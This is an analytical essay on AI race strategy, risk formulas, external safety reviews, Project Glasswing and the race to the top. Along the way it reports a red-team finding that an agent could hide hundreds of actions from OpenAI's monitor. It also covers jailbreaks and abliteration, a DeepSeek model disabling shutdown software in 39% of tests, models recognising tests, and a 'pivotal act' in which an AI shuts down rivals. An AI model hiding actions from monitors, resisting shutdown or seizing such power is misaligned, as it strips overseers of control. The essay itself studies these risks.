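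Outside examiners could correct for differences in candour, but much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside examiners who are given access work on the companies' terms. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks in which a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents. They had access to the company's code, interviewed about a dozen of its staff, and found several weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses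 that affected its working safeguards, but that the researchers had not verified this. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information.

METR's October review of Anthropic was much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. They thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they criticised the company's methods for establishing this. If they are right, the low risk is little evidence of how careful Anthropic is. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section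 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used much more private data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

These reviews don't show which company is more careful, since the examiners asked different questions and had different access. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to a comparison, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same assessment of the risks from agents working inside the companies. xAI and the Chinese developers, which the argument gives more reason to worry about, did not take part.

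### The malicious user

Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and can restrict or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded it. Users can also stop the model from refusing requests by retraining it or by altering its weights, a technique known as abliteration. The model's capabilities then matter much more than how well the developer trained it to refuse.

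The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested both refusals and abilities. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as developing an attack program, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

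Z.ai therefore looks less careful about misuse than its American competitors, but not indifferent to it. GLM-5.2 also resisted every publicly known attack that uses hidden instructions to take over an agent. The comparison of refusals is somewhat unfair to Z.ai, because CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public gets, but tested GLM-5.2 without any that Z.ai may add to its own service. It does fairly represent what an attacker has, because an attacker can download the same unfiltered model. CAISI regards these results as a lower bound on the danger, since it did not remove the model's refusals.

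CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then tested a stronger Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a full attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the best American models, but anyone with the hardware would soon be able to run it.

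A government that tests its rival's products has a stake in the result. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders hesitated. Politics may therefore affect what CAISI publishes, and when, more than how it tests. The assessment of GLM-5.2 describes its methods in detail and includes results that favour Z.ai.

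Chinese groups have begun to test Chinese models as well. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation, ran 34 evaluations on a DeepSeek model released in October 2026, without funding or special access from the company. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it received only a warning, but in 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun found it safer than earlier DeepSeek models, but cautioned that it often seemed to recognise the tests. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, a report in Chinese state media, Fangcun's chief executive argues that outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones. Open release does make a developer's claims easier to check, but it also makes misuse harder to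 prevent, and a single grade for carefulness hides this tradeoff.

### The hostile state

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives two reasons why a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. The first is that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run alignment risks that US companies "are carefully preventing". The second is that even if those projects avoid the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concludes that democracies should keep the largest lead they can.

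The first reason treats China as a careless company on a larger scale. Evidence about safeguards and testing is relevant here, though the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic make it hard to say that US companies are preventing the same risks. The second reason would remain even if every Chinese developer got an A for safety. Supporting it requires evidence that a lead in AI would give China a decisive military advantage, and that the Chinese government would use that advantage.

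Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. He agrees that it would be reckless for the United States to give up AI development while China continues. But a country can lead in model scores without leading in robotics, factories or cyber defence. A drone fleet also requires minerals, components, engineers and military units that know how to use the drones. Bauschard therefore asks which capability China would have, whether other countries could counter it, and how long the advantage would last.

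Amodei's defenders could reply that transformative AI might supply many of those missing pieces at once, by designing the weapons, the factories and the countermeasures, so a country that waited for proof of a decisive gap might act too late. Bauschard anticipates this reply and asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, we should assume that the United States would still control its own AI. An AI system could be both extremely powerful and obedient, so this doesn't refute Amodei. But the harder someone expects control to be, the less protection they should expect from a national lead, because more of the danger would come from AI in either country's hands.

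A large American lead could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed US companies were close to human-level AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could weaken safety standards on both sides until humans lose control altogether. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American company that races to beat China may give China a reason to start. However, they are judging China's present intentions, which could change faster than a rival could rebuild a lead.

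Chinese officials could also apply premise 2 to the United States. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their AI. An official in Beijing might see this as evidence of a hostile state with powerful AI and conclude that China should keep building its own.

### Companies that judge themselves

Each frontier company decides for itself whether its rivals are careless enough to justify building. OpenAI began with such a decision. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, contains premise 1 and a short version of premise 2. Altman and Musk co-founded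 OpenAI that December. By 2017 the founders had begun to distrust one another in the same way. Musk feared that the head of Google's DeepMind would become an AI dictator, and Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that the structure he wanted for OpenAI could make him one too.

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. Vox reported in 2023 that they said they left to build a company that put safety first, which implies that they did not think OpenAI did. Google, the company Altman had wanted to beat, invested about $400 million in Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, founded xAI in 2023 after years of criticising OpenAI. Distrust of existing developers had by then helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

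The founders may have been right about their rivals. On the institute's index, OpenAI scores 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind, and Anthropic scores 0.38 points higher than OpenAI. But xAI, whose founder also had reasons to distrust the others, received a failing grade. Evidently, founders can easily believe they will be more careful than the incumbents, whether or not it is true. Suppose three companies each run a 15% risk of catastrophe, but each estimates its own risk at 10% and the others' at 20%. All three would mistakenly accept premise 2.

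Vox observed that Anthropic's belief that it needs billions of dollars to do safety research could look self-serving. Part of the company's answer was a planned Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would own no shares in Anthropic and would eventually elect three of its five directors. Having no shares removes one source of bias, but Anthropic's board and others with ties to the company chose the first trustees.

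Even honest and unselfish developers can go wrong together. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when several actors want the same good outcome, each can take some step alone, and each has to estimate whether the step would help. Suppose that five developers are considering a system that would in fact do more harm than good. Each studies the question separately and has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to build. The chance that at least one of them builds it is

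1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

With ten developers, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 89%. If the five had to decide by majority vote, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance would fall to about 6%. The system gets built because the most optimistic developer decides, and that developer is more likely than the others to have overestimated the benefits, even though none of the five is careless or malicious.

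Bostrom and colleagues conclude that an actor in this position should give weight to what the others decided, for instance by sharing evidence with them or acting only if a majority would. A developer that wants to build when equally well-informed people have declined should take their refusal as a sign that it may be wrong. The example exaggerates the problem if developers make the same mistakes, as they might if they learned about AI risk from the same people and essays. The curse is also clearest for the first company to build. Later entrants can say that someone else has already taken the step, as Anthropic's founders could in 2021, but they can still overestimate how much their presence will improve the others' behaviour.

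Karnofsky's warning about trusting one's own systems too much also applies to judging other developers. He thought that deploying a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe because others are about to deploy something worse should be a last resort, since whoever decides may be biased towards acting first. In his scenario, Magma judges its rivals with help from an imaginary international agency that tracks projects to build transformative AI, acts against dangerous ones and helps share sensitive safety research with cautious developers. Nobody has created such an agency, and Karnofsky left open how it would decide who was cautious enough.

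## What a careful developer can do with a lead

Making one model safe does not make other developers' models safe. If Magma's system refuses to design a virus, a terrorist can use another company's, and a rival's agents might try to escape even if Magma's never do. So premise 3, that a careful developer can reduce the harm from others, holds only if Magma's work can affect systems it didn't build. One way is for other developers to imitate Magma, which is what Amodei means by a race to the top. The other ways are technical and depend on what Magma does in the months before anyone else has an equally capable system.

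In the inequality behind premise 4, making Magma's system safer lowers *a*, the risk that Magma adds. To lower *c*, the risk from everyone else, Magma has to change other developers' systems or protect the people those systems could harm. Karnofsky's plan for Magma includes both, and he divides it into phases based on whether Magma has a transformative system it can trust.

### Before Magma has a system it can trust

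In this phase Magma works on alignment and security, makes deals with other companies, and produces research that it can give away.

The alignment work is meant to make training reward what supervisors really want. Supervisors can split a task into steps small enough to check, or have a second AI check the first one's work for tricks. They can also test whether the system still behaves well in unfamiliar situations. This work makes Magma's system safer, but it helps with other systems only if their developers adopt the methods. Karnofsky thought the most valuable result would be a cheap technique that still worked on systems far more capable than people, though he did not expect one soon.

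Security protects outsiders more directly. A thief who copies Magma's weights gets its most capable system without its monitoring, and Magma immediately loses its lead. Karnofsky argued that even imperfect security is worth having, because a theft that takes months may come too late to matter, and the thief would also need much of the software and know-how that surrounds the model. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

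A deal could give a rival less reason to hurry. If the rival owned shares in Magma, it would profit from Magma's success, and the two could share safety findings with less fear of being overtaken. They could also agree to release whichever system turned out safer. That might be the rival's, because careful training makes an aligned system more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

Sharing information is harder, because the same finding can help with both safety and capabilities. A report on how a model learned to deceive its supervisors would help other developers watch for the same problem, but it might also reveal how Magma trains its models. Karnofsky favors spreading general lessons about where security holes and misalignment come from, since even a careless developer may fix a problem it knows about. Magma would share more sensitive findings privately with developers it considers cautious.

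### Once it has one

The next phase begins when Magma is confident that some of its systems are very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It can use them for safety research, for defence against attacks, and for monitoring other AI systems. Amodei (2026) expresses the same hope in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and counts AI among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

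Karnofsky hoped that a small lead would grow. Customers would prefer systems they knew to be safe, which would give careful developers the money and computing power to stay ahead. Eventually well-behaved AIs would greatly outnumber dangerous ones. According to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly hopes that aligned AIs will stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world, though Barak does not think the current path leads there.

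Outnumbering dangerous AIs helps only if defence can keep up with attack. A single successful release of an engineered virus would require defenders to notice the outbreak, then design, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and AI can speed up the design much more than the other steps. Karnofsky thought attackers could plausibly have such an advantage, but did not assume it. The balance probably varies by type of attack. Software should be one of the easier cases for defenders, because an AI can find a flaw, write a repair and test it entirely on a computer, an approach Anthropic has tried.

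### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected companies access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything as good. Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Two months later it publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, as Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding Mythos back from February to June probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was therefore doing what Karnofsky recommends, using part of a lead to improve other people's defences.

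The model found flaws far faster than anyone fixed them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to its own figures (reproduced in Openwall, 2026). Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among roughly 26,000 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had been reported to a maintainer. By November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Since VulnCheck's count, the number of reported flaws awaiting a fix had more than doubled, while the number of fixes had risen by 15.

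People were the bottleneck, because someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, find out who maintains the code and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to a passage from the company's update on longform.social. Anthropic could move much faster in its own systems, since it can tell its engineers to install a repair but has no such authority over the volunteers who maintain other people's software. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in those systems, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Many of those may have been minor, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

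A patch also protects users only after they install it. Anthropic explains in its first report on the project that flaws are usually published 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. A three-month lead is about as long as the 90-day wait. When the lead ends, people with the follower's model can look for the same flaws, and published patches will help them, as they helped GLM-5.3 attack unpatched versions of Firefox.

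The head start may also have been smaller than Anthropic suggests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders check. But the total number of repairs leaves out some of the benefit. Anthropic found other flaws for its partner companies, which can repair their own products without waiting for volunteers. The total also counts every repair equally, though one repair to a popular browser can protect more people than a hundred repairs to obscure programs. Glasswing probably made some important software safer, but it left thousands of known flaws that human attackers and runaway AI agents could exploit.

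### Three months of safety work

Magma could instead spend its lead on making its own next system safe. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a similar plan, in which a company worried about misalignment keeps racing until it is on the brink of superintelligence. It then stops and "burns the lead" on alignment research, releasing its system just before less worried rivals would overtake it. The company stops so late because very advanced AIs can help with the research. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and would much prefer a global pause, but finds it hard to think of anything better if a pause proves impossible.

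*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes different plans depending on how much time is available. If a leading company is two to nine months ahead, it spends that lead working on misalignment and then quickly hands the work over to AIs, in a way that may be "janky". A delay of one to three years would require the US government to secure the time. A ten-year delay would require strong international cooperation and would allow a slow, controlled increase in capabilities.

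Suppose that Magma reaches the brink on 1 January and that its follower will get there on 1 April. If Magma stops work on capabilities and moves its researchers and chips to safety work, it has three months before the follower catches up. In that time it could repair known weaknesses in its security and test its system thoroughly. METR and Redwood Research needed three weeks to probe OpenAI's monitoring, and METR needed 11 weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If Magma began an 11-week review on 1 January, it would have less than two weeks left to act on the findings.

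New research is harder to fit into a lead. If human researchers would need 25 years to learn how to make the next generation of systems safe, Magma's AIs would have to work 25 times as fast to finish in a year, 100 times as fast to finish in three months, and 300 times as fast to finish in one month. The need for human checking limits how far AI can speed up the work. If people must do a fraction *f* of the work at their usual pace, the whole job can go at most 1/*f* times as fast as it would with people alone, however quick the AIs are. With *f* at 2%, the limit is 50 times and the job takes at least six months, so a year's lead could be enough but a three-month lead could not. Magma could check less, but it would then be trusting its AIs to be honest before it knew whether they were aligned.

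Nobody knows how many years of work the problem needs. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project says that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, even with AIs helping. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, thinks developers cannot yet count on any available fix for models that cheat and lie, according to the introduction to his lectures, Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Some people at Anthropic are more hopeful. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* recounts a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds about the chance that aligning superintelligence requires a pause of ten years or more. The essay's author put it at 15% and Hatfield-Dodds at about 5%.

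A more modest goal might be achievable in a few months. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes "putting up bumpers", or building many largely independent safeguards that catch a misaligned model early enough to correct it. According to the essay, this should remove almost all the risk of unknowingly letting misaligned systems do severe harm, without further breakthroughs, as long as the systems are only about as capable as human experts. If each of four safeguards misses a misaligned model 30% of the time, and their failures are independent, all four miss it 0.8% of the time. But the failures may not be independent, because a model that recognises when it is being tested could fool several safeguards in the same way.

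A plan made of successive steps can fail if any one step fails. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's 2025 safety plan to work. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 43%.

The estimates from Anthropic's blog and the AI Futures Project conflict less than they seem to, because the blog's is for human-level systems and the AI Futures Project's is for superintelligence. Three months might be enough for Magma to use its January system under close watch, but it is much less likely to be enough to make that system's successors safe.

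Magma also has to recognise when its AIs are about to become dangerous. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to make AI safe from the ability to measure its risks and the ability to hold back when necessary. A lead lets Magma hold back for a while, but Magma still has to judge when to start. Its AIs will be less useful for research if it stops too early, and may already be dangerous if it stops too late. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a limited pause that depends less on perfect timing. The pausing company would move its staff to alignment and product work, and would resume training if the pause did not lead others to pause too.

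### Shorter and longer leads

A three-month lead may be optimistic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it has a plan much like the one Alexander describes, and expects the company to have less than a month of lead to use. This is plausible because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are nearly tied. In a month, Magma could run a three-week test of its monitoring and fix the worst faults. It would have to do almost everything else beforehand, while still racing.

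Amodei gives longer estimates. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So the size of Magma's lead depends on which rival it is measured against. Magma might have half a year before a Chinese company catches up, but it can use that time only if the American companies close to it are careful enough to be trusted with the lead, or stop too.

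With a full year, Magma could find a problem, retrain the system and test it again, perhaps several times. Outside reviewers could check the results, and other developers would have time to copy the methods. Open-source maintainers could work through more of the backlog Glasswing created. A year would still be much shorter than the slowdown the AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence requires.

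Delaying a model's release doesn't always shrink a developer's lead by the length of the delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind US companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the US companies. If US companies kept each new model private for six extra months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap in actual capability might hardly change. This is encouraging for a company that wants to give defenders early access to a model. The reasoning applies less to a rival such as OpenAI, which does its own frontier research.

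Postponing one step of development can also delay dangerous capabilities by less than the length of the postponement. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training does not stop its smaller experiments. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project used its model to estimate a delay of only two or three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The group estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The pre-training postponement still helps security, because it gives engineers six weeks to protect the weights before there is a new model to steal.

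### If the lead runs out

If April comes and Magma trusts neither its own system nor the follower's, it has few options left. One that Karnofsky considers is asking governments to suppress dangerous AI projects everywhere, by cyberattack or the threat of military force if necessary. His imaginary international agency would recommend this and Magma would support it. Governments have acted against dangerous technologies before, including chemical weapons and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Magma's lead could help by letting it show officials what the follower's system will soon be able to do. But the demonstration could backfire if officials decided to deploy the most advanced AI they could before their rivals did, so Karnofsky wants the approach to come from people who understand those governments and ideally have long-standing relationships with them.

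According to CA23, Anthropic's strategy ends in a different last resort. After using up its lead, the company would finish building superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive intervention that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. For example, the system might disable every other project that could build dangerous AI. This would answer the objection that a safe model does not stop an unsafe one, but it would give one company, or its AI, enormous power. A system that could find and shut down every rival data centre could probably shut down a government's computers too. Rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to hurry or to attack first. If three months of safety work had left a flaw in the system, the intervention itself could be catastrophic.

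CA23 says in the strategy's defence that it might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment were negligible, and that few other plans for lasting safety have been fully worked out. But if that risk were negligible, Magma would have had little reason to spend its lead on alignment.

Anthropic has not announced any such plan, and Amodei writes that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. *Claude's Constitution* counts an illegitimate seizure of power using AI among the most catastrophic outcomes, including one by Anthropic itself. However, sources in an Axios report, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), describe a common view inside the company that humanity should eventually give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. An old product slide described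 the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei rejected the idea of handing over government, and said that legitimacy and self-determination should never give way to efficiency or security. The principle is clear, but it would be hardest to follow if a dangerous rival were days away from deployment.

Karnofsky thought careful developers could succeed without a single decisive act. He hoped they would join forces until they could slow or stop the others, while leaving governments and borders mostly as they are. A coalition would concentrate less power in one place, but it takes time to build, and a company with a short lead doesn't have that time. In Karnofsky's final phase, misalignment is no longer a serious worry, but some people and governments may still try to seize power with the help of advanced AI. Magma's alignment research would not prevent this, because obedient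 AI would serve them too.

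## Whether joining the frontier lowers or raises total risk

To have a lead it can use, Magma has to train models at least as capable as anyone else's, which adds a strong competitor to the race. The other companies may respond by spending more, testing less and training their next models sooner. Premise 4 holds only if the good Magma does at the frontier outweighs both the harm from this added competition and the danger of Magma's own system.

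### A formula for the trade-off

The earlier inequality for premise 4 treated Magma's system and everyone else's as separate dangers, so Magma's risk added to theirs. A second formula is more favorable to Magma. It is based on the assumption that the first developer to reach transformative AI largely determines the outcome, so a careful company does some good just by getting there before a careless one.

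Let *b* be the risk of catastrophe if Magma stays out of the race. If Magma joins, let *q* be the chance that it arrives first, and *a* the risk of catastrophe if it does. Let *k* be the factor by which the added competition raises everyone's risk, including Magma's. With Magma in the race, the total risk is

*k*(*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*),

and Magma should join only if this is less than *b*.

Suppose Magma has an even chance of arriving first (*q* = 0.5), its own risk is 10%, and the risk without it is 20%. Leaving competition aside, the risk with Magma in the race is 15%, halfway between the two. If competition raises everyone's risk by a fifth (*k* = 1.2), the total is 18%, and Magma has made the world a little safer. At *k* = 1.4 the total is 21%, and Magma has made the world less safe, even though it was exactly as careful as it thought. The break-even value of *k* is 20/15, or about 1.33.

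Magma's margin depends on how much safer it is than its rivals, not on how safe it is. If *a* is 18% instead of 10%, the break-even value falls to 1.05, so a 5% rise in everyone's risk cancels the benefit of a safer leader. In general, the break-even value is 1/(1 − *q*(1 − *a*/*b*)). When *b* is 20%, it comes to:

| Magma's own risk | 1 in 3 chance of arriving first | 1 in 2 chance | 4 in 5 chance |
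|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 15% | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 18% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

Even these margins are generous, because followers have been reaching the leader's level within months. Less careful developers would therefore soon match a careful winner, and unless the winner found a way to restrain them or protect everyone else, the risk from them would be added to *a*.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence made with anything like present methods. Their view is an extreme case of the formula, in which *a* and *b* are equal and both close to 100%. The chance of arriving first then drops out, because a careful winner is as dangerous as a careless one, and the break-even value is exactly 1. Joining cannot lower the total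 risk, and it cannot raise it much either, since a risk of 95% can rise by only five points. To Yudkowsky and Soares, it matters whether anyone builds such a system, but hardly matters who does. The date also matters to them, though the formula has no term for it. If a race brings the catastrophe forward by five years, everyone loses those years and whatever chance they offered of stopping it.

People who disagree about Anthropic are therefore often disagreeing about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz similarly says that Anthropic looks great to people who think its methods can solve the problems and that the main requirement is competent, well-meaning staff, while those who think the problems are much harder than that see a grim outlook whichever company is ahead.

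### The race to the top

So far the formula includes only the benefit of Magma arriving first. If Magma's example also makes rivals more careful, the risk is lower than *b* even when a rival arrives first. Amodei claims this benefit for the race to the top. Suppose Magma's example cuts a rival's risk from 20% to 16%. If Magma has an even chance of arriving first and its own risk is 10%, joining lowers total risk as long as *k* is below 1.54. Without the effect on rivals, the limit would be 1.33.

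In November 2026, Amodei described how he thinks Anthropic influences the rest of the industry. Other companies can adopt its safety techniques once it publishes them, and its detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the press.

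Companies competing for a small number of researchers would plausibly copy whatever attracts those researchers. But Amodei calls the practice only "X", so outsiders can't trace any particular practice from Anthropic's recruits to a rival's policy. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite X whether or not they care about it, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

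Recruitment can also work against the race to the top. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* reports that Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who worked on pre-training, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 in search of a more cautious approach. Losing him should make OpenAI want a better reputation for safety, but it also left OpenAI with one fewer worried employee to argue for caution from the inside. Alberto Romero, in *the singularity paradox*, expects that as people who are frightened of AI leave the companies, those who remain will go faster. If Anthropic attracts the most careful people from other companies, it could lower its own risk while raising its rivals'.

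The usual evidence for Anthropic's influence is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which a company states what dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. This is the order one would expect if Anthropic set the example. However, Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because the companies were under the same pressure from regulators. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and a California law, SB 53, later made them compulsory for the largest developers.

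Regulation is only partly a rival explanation, though, because Anthropic influenced some of it. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Unlike an example, a law also binds companies that don't care what Anthropic's recruits think of them. But Anthropic then wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, that framework contains nothing binding about how the company uses its models internally. Anthropic has also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and if rivals match what Anthropic does, they can also match it in weakening their commitments.

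Embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are a more specific test. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Because the measure is so unusual and OpenAI adopted it so soon after Anthropic's announcement, it is better evidence of imitation than the frameworks are, although the White House was also encouraging companies to take similar steps. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes OpenAI as allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluators. He has also found that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, because even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets.

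### Speeding up the others

Amodei says the race to the top works better when a company is ahead, because it can do more to get others to improve, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, with many mistakes, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) outlines how the company's position changed during those six years. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy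 humanity* reported that the company was already arguing in July 2023 that it could not lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models.

Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. At the time, the company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale in November raised $81 billion, the most in history, and The Week's *Anthropic* quotes a prediction that the company will spend the money on computing power to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. Anthropic once hoped to avoid speeding up the field, but it now has more means to speed it up than almost anyone.

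Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race in three ways. It pushes the frontier forward itself. Chinese developers distil its models, so each advance also helps them. And its progress puts pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira also sees a moral effect. In a debate quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he argues that if people who are openly afraid of AI are building it, then it seems acceptable for anyone to build it. This may matter more to regulators and to engineers choosing a career than to competitors, who probably never felt they needed permission.

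The history of OpenAI's language models gives some idea of how one company's success draws in others. Before co-founding Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, an early form of the plan to get ahead and then be careful. GPT-3's release in 2020 led DeepMind to put more resources into such models, but the leaders of Google and Meta, like most Chinese companies, committed large sums only after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022.

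In that case, rivals reacted more strongly to a visible market than to a technical lead. If they still do, Anthropic's revenue and record share sale may speed up its rivals more than its benchmark scores do. The episode also suggests that *k* changes over time. The first company to show that a market exists can transform the race, whereas one more strong competitor may add little when several companies are already spending all they can raise. Anthropic has already joined, so its decision today is whether to stay. Its rivals would keep the methods they have learned and the investors they have attracted even if it left, so leaving would not undo the acceleration it has already caused. Karnofsky expects that progress would slow only slightly if worried people left the field. He could be right about 2026, but that would not justify what the company did earlier.

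The problem gets worse when developers join one after another. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and xAI followed. Suppose that each newcomer has an even chance of arriving first, believes it is half as risky as the developers already in the race, and raises everyone's risk by a fifth. By its own estimate, each newcomer lowers total risk by a tenth. But if all three are no safer than the developers they distrust, each raises total risk by a fifth, and together they raise it from 20% to about 35%.

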